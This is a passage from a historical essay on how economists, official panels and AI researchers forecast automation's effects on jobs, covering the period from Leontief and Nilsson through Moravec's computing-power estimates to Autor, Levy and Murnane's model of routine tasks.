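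A 10% saving of labour over twenty years is about half a percent a year, far less than the postwar growth in output per hour that the 1966 commission had measured. Leontief and Duchin calculated the 10% for an unchanged list of goods, so it is not a forecast of unemployment, because an economy can use the labour it saves to produce more. They also had to estimate how fast firms would adopt each machine, and their model could not show how wages and prices would respond.

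The result is milder than the comparison with horses implies, but the model covered machines that existed or were in sight around 1980. Those machines could do only some of what workers did, whereas a tractor could do nearly everything farmers had used a horse for.

### The official reports

Two American reports reached similar conclusions about the near future. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Computerized Manufacturing Automation* (1984) advised Congress on robots, computer-controlled machine tools and computer-aided design. The office expected no massive change in national employment during the 1980s. Few factories yet used the equipment, and robots were well established only for spot welding, spray painting and some handling of materials. The office also said that employment in an industry depends mainly on how much it produces, and only secondarily on its technology.

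The office was less reassuring about particular places and occupations. It expected automation to worsen unemployment around the Great Lakes and in the Middle Atlantic states, where metalworking was concentrated. In the long run it expected factories to need fewer machine operators, labourers and clerks, who held more than 60% of American manufacturing jobs in 1980. Workers who lost these jobs would find few openings at the companies that made the new machines. Firms had displaced workers even in Japan, which people often cited as proof that automation was harmless. They had done so less visibly, by shifting work to and from suppliers and by laying off mainly women and older people.

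The office called the possible long-term effect on the number and kind of jobs "enormous" and urged the government to start planning. It also wrote that factories with a few managers, designers and troubleshooters but no production workers would remain "only a remote possibility" for at least ten to fifteen years. This was a judgment about what engineering could achieve in that period, and much milder than calling the idea science fiction.

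*Technology and Employment*, a report by a National Academies panel, was more confident. The panel said that recent and prospective technology would not significantly raise total unemployment, although some people would go through "painful and costly adjustments". Much of its evidence concerned productivity. If machines had begun replacing workers unusually fast, output per worker should have jumped, but over the previous decade it had grown much more slowly than its postwar average. More than a million experienced American workers had lost their jobs each year from 1979 to 1983. The panel blamed this partly on imports, weak exports and a strong dollar, and partly on American manufacturers that had adopted new technology too slowly. It concluded, much as Callaghan had, that the country would probably lose more jobs by adopting technology slowly than by adopting it quickly.

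The weak productivity figures are good evidence that no great wave of automation had yet arrived, but little evidence of what machines that nobody had built could do. The National Academies panel advised "considerable skepticism" towards most forecasts of this kind, and the forecasts it reviewed disagreed. Roessner and colleagues predicted in 1985 that office automation could displace up to 40% of clerical workers in finance and insurance by 2000. A year later another official panel found massive losses of clerical jobs unlikely. Roessner's team had asked experts how office machines would improve, then matched the improvements to clerical tasks. The National Academies panel objected that they had assumed rapid adoption, unchanged jobs and little extra demand for clerical work.

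### Nilsson's argument

Everyone so far had been arguing about machines that could do some jobs and not others. When such a machine takes over one kind of work, people can move to another. Nils Nilsson, who was president of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, asked what would happen when there was no other kind. Trappl and Vasko (1983), in *Papers for Task Force Meeting on Future and Impacts of Artificial Intelligence*, printed a short version of his argument, which he expanded in his 1984 article. It runs as follows:

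1. Within about fifty years, machines will be able to do all or nearly all of the world's work, physical and mental.
2. Automation may well make the economy grow, and growth will create new kinds of work.
3. If machines can do anything people can do, they can do the new work too. Growth therefore need not increase the number of jobs for people.
4. Most people live on wages. Unless the rules for sharing income change, most of them will be poor in a world richer than any before it.
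5. Society should therefore separate income from employment.

Nilsson accepted that the amount of work would grow but denied that people would do it, so his argument does not commit the fixed-amount-of-work fallacy. An economist could not answer him with the examples of 1886 or Bell Canada, in which the new work went to people because no machine could do it.

Nilsson thought the outcome could be good. He found it odd that people feared the end of work when most would rather spend their time on something other than their jobs. He thought they feared losing their income and the purpose and recognition that jobs provide. In his view, people could live full lives without paid work, and the hardest problem would be moving from one economic system to the other without causing misery. He saw creating unnecessary jobs as just another, unpleasant way of handing out income.

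His colleagues at the 1983 meeting were less sure. Margaret Boden, a British philosopher and cognitive scientist, expected factory and clerical jobs to be "decimated". She was unsure whether enough new ones would appear, since AI could potentially do any job that did not need personal human contact. Makoto Nagao of Kyoto University expected AI to create more jobs than it removed, and thought robots could not become clever enough to displace many people in the near future. Roger Schank and Stephen Slade of Yale saw little risk of unemployment in the next ten years, because AI programs were expensive and few people could write them. Yet they thought an AI program might make a discovery worthy of a Nobel prize in the next century. These researchers disagreed mainly about how soon such machines would come and what people would do next.

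### Simon's wage equation

Nilsson's third step leaves out comparative advantage, which Herbert Simon had relied on in 1960. Even if a machine can do a new job, the machine may be more valuable doing something else. There is therefore always some wage at which everyone who wants a job can have one, though Simon conceded that this wage might be very low.

He had a further reason for optimism, which he put as an equation. Suppose the economy produces a single good. Competition pushes its price down to what it costs to make, so for each unit of the good:

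wage × labour per unit + (1 + interest) × capital per unit = 1

All amounts are in units of the good itself. Capital is the share of earlier output that goes into making the new unit, for example as machinery. The producer has to earn that share back with interest, and the rest goes to labour.

If a unit of output takes 0.5 units of labour and 0.4 units of capital, and the interest rate is 5%, capital costs 1.05 × 0.4 = 0.42. That leaves 0.58 for labour, so the wage is 0.58 ÷ 0.5 = 1.16. If automation then cuts labour to 0.4 units without changing capital, the same 0.58 pays for less labour, and the wage rises to 0.58 ÷ 0.4 = 1.45. As long as the interest rate stays the same, a machine that saves labour without using more capital makes workers better off.

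Interest may not stay the same:

| | Labour per unit | Capital per unit | Interest | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 0.5 | 0.4 | 5% | 1.16 |
| After automation | 0.4 | 0.4 | 5% | 1.45 |
| Owners take the whole gain | 0.4 | 0.4 | 34% | 1.16 |
| Owners take more than the gain | 0.4 | 0.4 | 50% | 1.00 |

At 50% interest, 0.6 of each unit goes to capital and the wage drops to 1.00, below its level before automation. This illustrates Nilsson's objection that the owners of the machines may keep what the machines save. A defender of Simon can answer that a 50% return would lead people to save more and build more machines, until competition among the owners brought the return back down. This is reasonable to expect if machines are easy to copy and producers still need workers to run them.

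Nilsson was writing about a world that would not need workers. If labour per unit falls to zero, the wage disappears from the equation, and we can no longer use it to work out what a person can earn. All output goes to capital, at an interest rate of 150% in this example. Comparative advantage still guarantees a job at some wage. But if a machine can do an hour of someone's work for 0.1, no employer will pay that person more than 0.1 for it, and, as with Leontief's horses, that may not be enough to live on.

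So the dispute depended on whether machines would ever be able to do nearly everything, and how cheaply. Economics could not settle that, and many people thought the answer was obvious.

### What people called fantasy

The Conservative Political Centre's *Cashing in on the Chips* (1979), a British party pamphlet, took some of these claims seriously and dismissed others. It listed 40% of private clerical and administrative jobs in the service industries as at risk, and up to two-thirds of those in public services. But it called the threat to employment as a whole "a non-problem", arguing that automation had always created more jobs than it destroyed and that the real difficulty would be retraining three to five million people within a decade. It also ruled out thinking machines, saying that a chip could "never be capable of creative leaps" and that a computer could not handle any task that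 nobody could write down as rules.

Most people on either side of the debate would have agreed that computers would take clerical and factory jobs. By the late 1970s this was a common fear, and governments planned for it. Economists took the prediction of permanent mass unemployment seriously enough to argue against it, but they often offered no argument against the idea that machines would soon do almost all work, including the thinking.

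Readers of *AI Magazine* reacted in much the same way in five letters about Nilsson's article, which the magazine printed with his reply under the heading *AI's Impact on Employment* (Kornell, Park, Dungan and colleagues, 1985). Robert Park of Ohio had asked several friends who did not work with computers about Nilsson's remark that many AI scientists expected machines to surpass the human mind within fifty years. A typical answer was that these scientists had "been watching too much television". Park agreed. He thought a machine would probably never learn a language just by listening and watching, as small children do, and doubted that one could do original AI research. Nilsson replied that Park had not said whether he thought the technical problems were too hard or believed that living minds had something no machine could have, and that he would not want to bet on either obstacle stopping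 AI.

A few friends of one reader are weak evidence of what the public thought, but two other letters, from people who took the social questions seriously, also separated job losses from human-level AI. Joop Schopman of Utrecht rejected Nilsson's hypothesis that AI would compete with people in everything, but still expected AI and other technologies to cause "enormous" unemployment. David Drager of the University of Pennsylvania accused Nilsson of the kind of fantasy researchers produce when they want funding. Part of his objection was that after fifty years of automation, many more people had jobs than in the 1930s. But he insisted that automation had also ruined many of the workers it displaced, and asked how often a factory had held a vote on whether to automate.

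Nilsson answered that workers should have a third option. They could automate and lose both a dull job and its income, or refuse and keep both. The third option was to automate and use the extra output to pay everyone an income that did not depend on work. Nilsson called a vote that offered only the first two "a rigged election". Schopman had already argued in his letter that a government would have to tax the owners of the automated factories to fund this income, and he expected them to leave for countries with lower taxes.

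## 1987 to 2005: AI researchers stop talking about human-level AI

The AI industry began to collapse in 1987, two years after Nilsson's exchange with his readers. Most AI researchers programmed in a language called Lisp, and companies such as Symbolics and Texas Instruments sold expensive workstations built to run it. According to Senator, these machines could not compete with the general-purpose workstations of Sun and Apollo, which cost far less and had many more buyers.

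The software companies did little better. Several sold "shells", which were expert systems without the rules, for customers to fill with knowledge of their own business. Few customers wanted one, because collecting the knowledge was the expensive part. Those who did build expert systems had to hire new specialists to maintain them, even though the programs were supposed to reduce the need for specialists. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff looking after its own systems, according to Communications of the ACM's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, and few other companies could afford that.

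The military withdrew funding at about the same time. At the end of 1987 DARPA gave up on the self-driving land vehicle, the showpiece of its Strategic Computing programme. The programme's work on speech recognition had gone well, but other parts had disappointed and the Reagan administration was cutting budgets. DARPA's leaders moved its computer research towards fast numerical calculation.

Japan's Fifth Generation project completed its planned ten years in the early 1990s without producing the intelligent computers it had promised. Its engineers had concentrated on increasing the number of logical inferences their machines could make per second. Włodzisław Duch, a Polish researcher on neural networks, wrote in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (Hanson, Duch and colleagues, 1998) that "not much came out of it".

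One large project, Douglas Lenat's Cyc, kept a broader aim. It began at a research consortium, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, as an attempt to write down common sense. Lenat estimated that entering an encyclopedia's worth of everyday knowledge would take about 2,000 person-years, after which the program could learn the rest by reading. His team never managed to combine the knowledge into a consistent whole. In 1994, as the consortium broke up, Cyc moved to a private company, which still sells it.

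Historians usually call this slump the second AI winter, counting the cuts of the early 1970s as the first. Communications of the ACM argues instead that the field grew steadily through the 1970s and that this slump was the first real winter. Senator dates its end to the mid-1990s, but *Between the Booms*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that attendance at AI conferences fell from its 1986 peak until about 1999 and did not fully recover until the early 2010s. The slump was mainly American and British. In South Korea, funding for AI rose through the late 1980s and early 1990s.

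### The cost of broken promises

Sociologists who study expectations in science examine how promises about a technology attract money and staff before there are many results, and what happens to the people who made those promises when the results don't come. AI in the 1980s is a clear example. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, who had led the work on DENDRAL, campaigned for public money by warning that Japan would overtake the United States in computing. He called for "a kind of space shuttle program" for knowledge systems. When expert systems disappointed, everyone who worked under the name "artificial intelligence" lost credibility, including people who had promised nothing, and the easiest remedy was to stop using the name.

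In a 2005 New York Times report, *Behind Artificial Intelligence, a Squadron of Bright Real People*, Markoff described computer scientists who had avoided the term "artificial intelligence" for fear of being seen as dreamers. According to Senator, researchers applying for grants in an AI winter write "decision support" or "optimization" instead. Companies that still automated decisions with if-then rules began to call those rules "business logic".

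Much of the period's progress, including some of the best work, came from research that was not called AI. At IBM, Fred Jelinek's group built a speech recogniser that learned from a large collection of text which words tend to follow which, without any rules of grammar. By 1984 it could transcribe speech from a vocabulary of 5,000 words, although a mainframe needed a night for each sentence. By the late 1990s a home computer could do this fast enough to be useful. IBM did not consider the project AI, and most researchers on neural networks, which also learn from examples, described their field as machine learning or pattern recognition.

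The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who became head of MIT's AI laboratory in 1997, complained that "nobody talks about replicating the full gamut of human intelligence any more" and that researchers had retreated into specialised problems. The psychologist Steven Pinker attributed the change to commerce, saying in MIT News' *Rethinking artificial intelligence* that since the 1980s researchers had cared more about getting software to market than about the principles of intelligence.

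It is hard to tell how much their beliefs had changed too, because no expert surveys from the 1980s or 1990s are known. Two pieces of evidence suggest different answers. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1998 that many long-time AI researchers scoffed at the idea of fully intelligent machines within a few decades and thought a few centuries more believable. But in August 1992 the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines held a workshop on how to build a machine that thinks. The participants generally agreed that a mind need not be biological, and most of them thought computers would match the brain's processing power in ten to forty years. People who accept an invitation to such a workshop are likely to be optimists, and matching the brain's processing power is not the same as matching its intelligence. Still, some researchers were willing to discuss machines that think in private, though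 they seldom wrote about them in print.

### Those who kept forecasting

A small circle of people made most of the public forecasts of the 1990s. Muehlhauser attributes 18 of the 65 forecasts in his collection to a close-knit group of futurists who met on mailing lists or corresponded with people who did. Moravec, who worked at Carnegie Mellon University, supplied much of the arithmetic behind their forecasts.

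In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. He expected it to speed up progress, partly by creating still better intelligences, until people could no longer foresee what came next. He called this point the Singularity. Because a critic had remarked that AI enthusiasts had been saying "thirty years" for thirty years, Vinge added that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030, a range narrow enough to be proved wrong, unlike McCarthy's "five to 500 years".

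Vinge also expected automation to move into higher and higher levels of work, leaving productive jobs to a shrinking elite, until the old predictions of "true technological unemployment" came true. *The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) described robots that would learn by trial and error in the 2010s, rehearse tasks in simulation in the 2020s and reason in the 2030s. Moravec thought that after 2050 their successors could replace people "in every essential task", including running companies and doing research. So in the 1990s, the people who predicted the end of human work were largely those who still predicted human-level AI.

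The inventor Ray Kurzweil reached the widest audience, with *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). The forecasts in the table are for different things, and several of them concern only hardware:

| Forecast | What would arrive | When |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | The brain's computing power in a $10 million supercomputer | Before 2010 |
| Moravec, 1988 | The same in a $1,000 personal computer | By 2030 |
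| Vinge, 1993 | Intelligence greater than human | 2005 to 2030 |
| Moravec, 1998 | The brain's computing power in home computers | Before 2030 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | The brain's computing power for $1,000 | 2019 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Machines with human-level intelligence | 2029 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | The Singularity | 2045 |

### Moravec's calculation

Moravec started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because scientists understood what it computes and robot builders had written programs that do the same thing. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, sets out the calculation:

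1. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, roughly ten times a second. That makes ten million detections a second.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for one detection. Matching the retina therefore takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second).
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. If the rest of it computes as densely, matching the whole brain takes 100 million MIPS.
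4. A personal computer in 1997 ran at a little over 100 MIPS. It had to become about a million times faster at the same price, which takes twenty doublings.

The date then depends on how long each doubling takes. By Moravec's figures, the computing power that a given sum would buy doubled every two years until about 1980, every 18 months in the 1980s, and every year by the late 1990s. Twenty doublings from 1997 would take until 2017 at the fastest rate, 2027 at the middle rate and 2037 at the slowest, and Moravec chose the 2020s as his date.

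The third step is the weakest, since nobody knew whether the retina was typical. Anders Sandberg, commenting on the paper, pointed out that the retina is flat and highly specialised, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network. His separate estimate, based on the number of connections in the cortex and how often they carry signals, was 100 times larger. Kurzweil, in *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence*, multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second, which comes to about 200 times Moravec's figure.

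If computers double in power every year, a hundredfold error in estimating the brain's computing power moves the predicted date by less than seven years. Kurzweil's estimate was much higher than Moravec's, yet his date was earlier, so he must have expected computers to improve faster. The predictions depended far more on the assumption that the doubling would continue for decades than on the exact estimate of the brain's computing power.

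Moravec had been estimating how much computing power human-level AI would need since the early 1970s. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls that colleagues found his first estimate, a trillion operations a second, "horribly pessimistic". McCarthy, his adviser, believed that the computers of the day were already fast enough and that only ideas were missing. By 1998 Moravec's estimate was a hundred times higher, but colleagues now thought him a wild optimist because they had lowered their own hopes much further than he had lowered his.

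### Who would write the program

A computer as powerful as a brain would still need a program, and Moravec's calculation did not include the time needed to write one. The economist Robin Hanson made this point in 1998. Moravec had shown that chess, speech recognition and machine vision improved as computers got faster. Hanson replied that many AI researchers had avoided those subjects because they depended on speed, and had chosen problems where the program needed more knowledge. He saw no particular reason to expect faster computers to help with that.

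Moravec answered that AI had never been tested fairly because researchers' computers were too weak. Computers became far cheaper between 1960 and 1990, but AI researchers' budgets for them shrank just as fast. In the mid-1960s they worked on machines that cost $10 million, and by the late 1980s on workstations that cost $10,000. Throughout this period, a typical program ran at about 1 MIPS, which he estimated was roughly the power of an insect's nervous system. He argued that thirty years of disappointment therefore did not show that AI lacked some deep idea. After 1990 the computing power available to researchers began to double every year, and machines could soon read print, transcribe speech and drive long distances on roads.

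He also partly answered the question of who would write the program. At 10 MIPS, programs that read printed text relied on programmers' descriptions of letter shapes. Above 100 MIPS, programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples, and the best of them learned everything that way. More computing power therefore reduced the programming that people had to do, because the machine could adjust thousands of settings that no programmer had time for. This is a much better answer than the story about budgets, although it was based on a few narrow tasks.

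Hanson then asked whether Moravec would dismiss most AI researchers and spend their salaries on supercomputers for the rest. Moravec calculated that a thousand researchers on ordinary computers would have powerful enough machines in year 20, while ten researchers on supercomputers would have them in year 14. But he doubted that ten people could get through all the necessary trial and error by then. In saying so, he conceded a good part of Hanson's objection. If progress also depends on the number of experiments, a forecast needs an estimate of how many it will take, and Moravec had only the observation that evolution had succeeded with a finite number.

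Vinge accepted the objection and built it into his forecast. He expected the software to involve many false starts, so intelligent machines would arrive only once hardware was much more powerful than the brain. He also acknowledged that he might be wrong if single neurons did far more computing than most people believed. In that case, the computers of 1993 could be ten billion times too weak, and progress in hardware might level off before they caught up.

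### Moravec's paradox

Moravec cared so much about computing power because AI programs had done badly when researchers first connected them to cameras and mechanical arms in the early 1970s. Programs that only reasoned did about as well as first-year university students. The best programs for controlling robots took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, often failed, and did worse than an infant. By 1991, Carnegie Mellon had built two desk-sized computers that played chess at grandmaster level, but a robot that could find and move the pieces on an ordinary board would still have been complex and unreliable.

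This pattern is now called Moravec's paradox. Machines can easily do formal reasoning that people find difficult, but they struggle with seeing and moving, which people find easy. Moravec attributed this to evolution. Animals have depended on sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years, and large parts of the brain have become extremely good at them. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people do it badly, though they had not noticed until they could compare themselves with computers. Moravec estimated that an average computer of 1991 was a million times better than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow kinds of reasoning such as chess, and a million times worse at perception, movement and common sense.

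Michie had made the same observation about the walk to the tobacconist's, and Simon had expected people to keep the jobs that need flexible hands and senses. Moravec added an explanation and a rough measure of the gap. If he was right, computers threatened a bookkeeper's job more than a cleaner's, the opposite of what people watching factory robots expected. In the 2000s, economists included a similar distinction in their account of the labour market.

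Moravec expected computers to master even the hard skills within fifty years. He compared human abilities to a landscape and computing power to a rising flood. The peaks were movement, hand-eye coordination and dealing with other people. The water had covered arithmetic fifty years earlier and was now reaching chess and theorem proving. In 1996 a program called EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for sixty years, after running for five weeks on a modest computer.

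### Deep Blue

In May 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, in a six-game match. Kasparov had won their first match 4–2 in 1996. In the rematch they were level after five games, with one win each and three draws, and Kasparov resigned the sixth early. Deep Blue's win came forty years after Simon predicted, in 1957, that a computer would do this within ten years.

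Deep Blue chose its moves by looking ahead. Suppose it is considering two moves, and it scores the positions that could follow, with higher numbers better for itself:

| Deep Blue's move | Score after reply 1 | Score after reply 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | +1 |
| B | −5 | +3 |

Move B could lead to the best position, but the opponent would choose the reply that leads to −5. Deep Blue therefore plays A, which guarantees at least 0. Once it has examined A and found the reply to B that leads to −5, it doesn't need to look at the other reply to B, because B is already worse than A.

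Skipping such replies greatly reduces the work. Deep Blue looked ahead 14 turns on average, seven for each player. With about 35 legal moves in a typical position, that makes some four billion trillion sequences, which would take Deep Blue more than 600,000 years at 200 million positions a second. In the ideal case, skipping replies cuts the number to about 64 billion, which would take around five minutes. Deep Blue's speed came from 256 chips that could only play chess. Grandmasters had helped IBM's team tune the scoring, and the machine also stored many known openings and endings.

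In the 1950s and 1960s, some AI researchers believed that understanding how to play great chess would mean understanding the core of human thought. Deep Blue showed that a machine could play great chess without anyone learning much about thought, and most researchers did not regard it as a step towards general intelligence. Its builders did not claim that it was intelligent. Duch pointed out that chess is comparatively easy to represent as a search through possible moves, that Go is much harder, and that everyday thinking is harder still. Deep Blue's chess chips also had no other use, and Moravec estimated that without them it was an ordinary computer of about 1,000 MIPS.

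Moravec disagreed. Kasparov had said he sensed an "alien intelligence" in the machine's play, and Moravec thought the world's best player was a better judge of that than engineers who knew how the machine worked. He also used the match to support his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue's chess power was equivalent to about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his figure for a person, and he found it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess. But that fraction had no support apart from the match, so the match hardly tests his estimate.

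### The desert race

The next public success was in perception and movement. On 8 October 2005, 23 driverless vehicles set out on a 132-mile race through the Mojave Desert organised by DARPA, which had abandoned its own land vehicle eighteen years earlier. Five finished, and breakdowns, failed sensors and computer faults stopped the rest, according to Weiss in *Road Warriors*. The winner, a Volkswagen named Stanley modified by a Stanford team, took six hours and 53 minutes. Its software weighed probabilities from large amounts of sensor data instead of following rules of logic.

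Moravec told Markoff that many informed observers had expected such problems to remain unsolved for decades, "but now everyone knows differently". Markoff reported that researchers had begun to talk of an "A.I. spring", with safer cars as the application they had in mind.

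## 1990 to 2010: the economists' account of what computers could not do

In 2004, the year before Stanley crossed the Mojave Desert, two American economists gave driving in traffic as an example of work that computers could not take over. They based this on a theory of which tasks suit computers, which they had published with a colleague in 2003. Until then, most of the debate had been about how many jobs computers would destroy, and that debate had revived in the 1990s.

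### Rifkin and Krugman

The best-known warning of the decade was *The End of Work* (1995) by Jeremy Rifkin, an American writer and campaigner. He summarised his case that year in Mother Jones' *Will there be a job for me in the new Information Age?*, writing that automation could displace people from as many as 90 million jobs in an American labour force of 124 million. He expected the "virtual extinction" of factory workers, secretaries, sales clerks, bank tellers, librarians and middle managers, among others. He told Government Technology, in an interview titled *Jeremy Rifkin*, that blue-collar factory workers would almost vanish from the world by 2020.

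After a television debate with Rifkin, Laura Tyson, an economic adviser to President Clinton, gave the standard reply that the car had destroyed jobs in the buggy trade but created more on the assembly line. Rifkin found this compelling but thought it might no longer hold, because factories with hardly any workers would make the new products. Nilsson had made the same point in 1984 about machines that might exist in fifty years, but Rifkin applied it to the machines of 1995, which could do far less. As evidence he cited slow job growth after the recession of the early 1990s and a fall of 101,000 in American payrolls in May 1995. He expected a deep recession, and proposed tax credits for companies that shortened the working week and shared their profits.

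Paul Krugman, an economist at MIT, thought that such warnings rested on an elementary mistake. In *The Accidental Theorist* (1997) he imagined an economy of 120 million workers that makes only hot dogs and buns, which people always eat together. Technology first halves the work needed to make a hot dog, and later does the same for buns:

| Days of work per hot dog | Days of work per bun | Output of each (millions a day) | Hot-dog workers (millions) | Bun workers (millions) |
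|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 30 | 60 | 60 |
| 1 | 2 | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| 1 | 1 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

After the first change, hot-dog output rose by a third and hot-dog makers cut 20 million jobs, while bun makers hired 20 million people. A reporter who visited only the hot-dog makers might conclude that the rest of the economy would also lose jobs as output rose. Krugman called this a fallacy of composition, the mistake of assuming that what is true of one industry is true of the whole economy.

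He was criticizing a book by the journalist William Greider, but later that year, in *Is Capitalism Too Productive?*, he extended the criticism to Rifkin. The American economy had behaved much like the example. Between 1970 and 1997, its output of manufactured goods roughly doubled while factory employment fell slightly. Output of services also doubled, but service workers' productivity hardly improved, so their number grew by 90%. The country gained more than 45 million jobs in total. Americans earned about three times as much per head as in the late 1940s and saved a smaller share of it, so they had not run out of things to buy.

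Western Europe did have mass unemployment, and France's Socialists had just won an election promising to share out work through a 35-hour week. Krugman blamed rigid labour markets and bad economic policy. The comparison with the United States supports him, because American companies could buy the same computers and robots.

Falling unemployment then seemed to settle the matter. American unemployment was 7.5% in late 1992, according to Krugman's *The Dismal Science*. His Harvard Business Review article *How Fast Can the U.S. Economy Grow?* (1997) reported that by the summer of 1997 most economists thought the country had about as many people in work as it could sustain, or more. Unemployment kept falling, to about 4% in 2000, and the next recession did not begin until 2001.

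These figures refute Rifkin's forecast for the 1990s, but they are not evidence of what more capable machines would do. Krugman's example works even if machines make every hot dog, because all 120 million people can then make buns, but it fails if machines make the buns too. He pointed out that an economist in 1840 could not have said what other Americans would do once 2% of the population grew all the food, but could have trusted that the economy would have useful work for them. That trust would have been justified, but throughout the period there was plenty of work that machines could not do.

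Krugman did not dismiss automation. In *White Collars Turn Blue*, a 1996 article for The New York Times Magazine written as if from 2096, he imagined that computers had taken over routine office work and the traditional white-collar worker had almost disappeared. There were still no robot plumbers, and more than four million people drove minivans along routes chosen by computers. Like Moravec, he thought physical tasks would be harder to automate than work with symbols. He also expected degrees to lose most of their value, because much of graduates' work was analysing symbols.

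### Routine and non-routine tasks

Graduates' pay had in fact been rising compared with other people's, and economists suspected computers. To explain why, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, divided jobs into tasks. They called a task routine if a machine could do it by following explicit rules that a programmer had written. The word has nothing to do with boredom. Driving a lorry across Kansas may be dull, but it was not routine in this sense, because nobody could write down the rules. They also separated manual tasks from cognitive ones, which gave four kinds of work:

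| | Routine | Non-routine |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | Bookkeeping, calculating: computers replace workers | Legal writing, medical diagnosis, managing people: computers assist workers |
| Manual | Sorting, repetitive assembly: computers replace workers | Cleaning, lorry driving: computers have little effect |

They then built a model of routine work and non-routine thinking, leaving out non-routine manual work:

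output = (routine labour + computers)^(1−β) × (non-routine labour)^β

Computers and routine workers appear in the same bracket because either can do routine work. Non-routine labour appears separately because production needs some of both kinds of work. The number β, between 0 and 1, measures how important non-routine labour is.

Employers will not pay a person more for a routine task than a computer would cost, so the routine wage falls with the price of computing. Companies then use much more routine work, nearly all of it from machines, and this makes each hour of non-routine work more productive. With β at one half, the wages are:

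| Price of computing | Routine wage | Non-routine wage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.00 |

Suppose a clerk earns 0.50 doing routine work and is half as good at non-routine work. Cheaper computing then cuts her routine pay to 0.25. If she moves to non-routine work, where someone equally good at both kinds of work earns 1.00, she earns 0.50 again. A colleague who is only a quarter as good at non-routine work earns 0.25 in either job, half his old wage. A colleague who is equally good at both doubles his pay by moving.

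Autor and colleagues assumed that everyone in their model has a job, so it can't show whether Rifkin was right about unemployment, only which work people will do and what it will pay. Levy and Murnane made a similar assumption in their 2004 book. Bautz's 2004 interview about the book, in *The New Division of Labor*, starts from the expectation that the economy will return to full employment and focuses on what kind of jobs people will have.

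A bank teller's job contains both kinds of task. Counting money and updating balances are routine, while calming an angry customer or working out which loan would suit someone is not. A hypothetical branch has four tellers who together work 160 hours a week, 120 on routine tasks and 40 on the rest. If cash machines take over 100 of the routine hours, the remaining 60 hours are enough work for one and a half tellers. But if the bank then finds it worthwhile for tellers to spend 100 hours on advice and sales, it needs three, and most of their work is no longer routine. Rifkin had put tellers on his list of vanishing occupations, but American banks still employed about half a million of them in 2010. Autor used this example in 2015 to defend the view that people would go on finding work.

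### What the data showed

The claim that computers replace routine work would be circular if "routine" meant whatever a computer can do by rules. Autor and colleagues avoided this by using existing Labor Department ratings, made to help employment offices match people to jobs. Examiners had observed workplaces and rated more than 12,000 occupations. Autor and colleagues chose five of these ratings. For instance, they used planning and directing activities to represent non-routine work with people, and finger dexterity to represent routine manual work.

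They combined the ratings with census and survey data on who held which jobs between 1960 and 1998. The scale ranks jobs by where they would have stood in 1960, so the average for that year is 50:

| Kind of task | 1960 | 1970 | 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-routine analytic | 50.0 | 51.9 | 58.7 |
| Non-routine interactive | 50.0 | 50.7 | 62.2 |
| Routine cognitive | 50.0 | 53.1 | 44.4 |
| Routine manual | 50.0 | 53.5 | 49.2 |
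| Non-routine manual | 50.0 | 46.2 | 41.3 |

Both kinds of routine work grew in the 1960s, when few companies had computers, but had declined by 1998. From the 1970s, the industries that adopted computers fastest generally also shifted most from routine to non-routine thinking. There was no significant relationship between the two in the 1960s, so it is less likely that these industries were already changing for some other reason. Industries that had done more routine work in 1960 went on to use more computers, as the model predicts, but this explained only about a tenth of the differences in computer use between industries.

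The change also happened inside occupations. In 1976 a government careers handbook described secretaries as people who typed, took shorthand and dealt with callers. By 2000 it described them as training new staff and doing research on the internet. Autor and colleagues calculated that changes in tasks could explain about 60% of the growth in demand for college-educated workers relative to other workers between 1970 and 1998. Almost half of the explained growth came from changes within occupations that kept the same name.

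The 60% figure is the weakest of these results, and the timing of the decline in routine cognitive work is better evidence. The researchers called the calculation illustrative, and the ratings are crude stand-ins for what they wanted to measure. When they tried other plausible ratings, the link between computers and that decline was statistically significant only in the 1990s.

The data showed that computers had so far raised the demand for graduates, contrary to Krugman's essay. In a 2011 column, reprinted in part in History of Information's *Krugman Discusses the Impact of Artificial Intelligence and Automation on Jobs*, he described a "hollowing out" of the American job market since about 1990. Well-paid and badly paid jobs had both grown quickly, while middle-wage jobs had lagged. The four kinds of task help to explain this, because many clerical and factory jobs were routine and paid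 middling wages, while cleaners earned little but did work that no computer could do.

### Knowing more than we can tell

Autor and colleagues explained why so many tasks were beyond computers by quoting Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher: "We can know more than we can tell." Economists now call this Polanyi's paradox. Polanyi had written in 1966 that thorough schooling in the theory of the motor car could not replace a driver's skill. Dreyfus had based his criticism of AI on a similar idea, and the builders of expert systems had run into the problem when they questioned specialists.

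If the people who do a task can't state its rules, a programmer can't write them into software, and a faster computer doesn't help. Cheaper computing would therefore lead companies to automate more and more routine tasks, but not tasks like these. Almost every job includes something that people do without knowing how, such as recognising a worn part or noticing that a customer is confused, so most workers seemed safe from complete replacement.

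Engineers could sometimes get around the problem by changing the task. A cash machine can't compare signatures, so it uses a card and a PIN. Herbert Simon had pointed out in 1960 that a machine needs less flexibility if its surroundings are controlled. This is why robots worked in factories long before they worked elsewhere.

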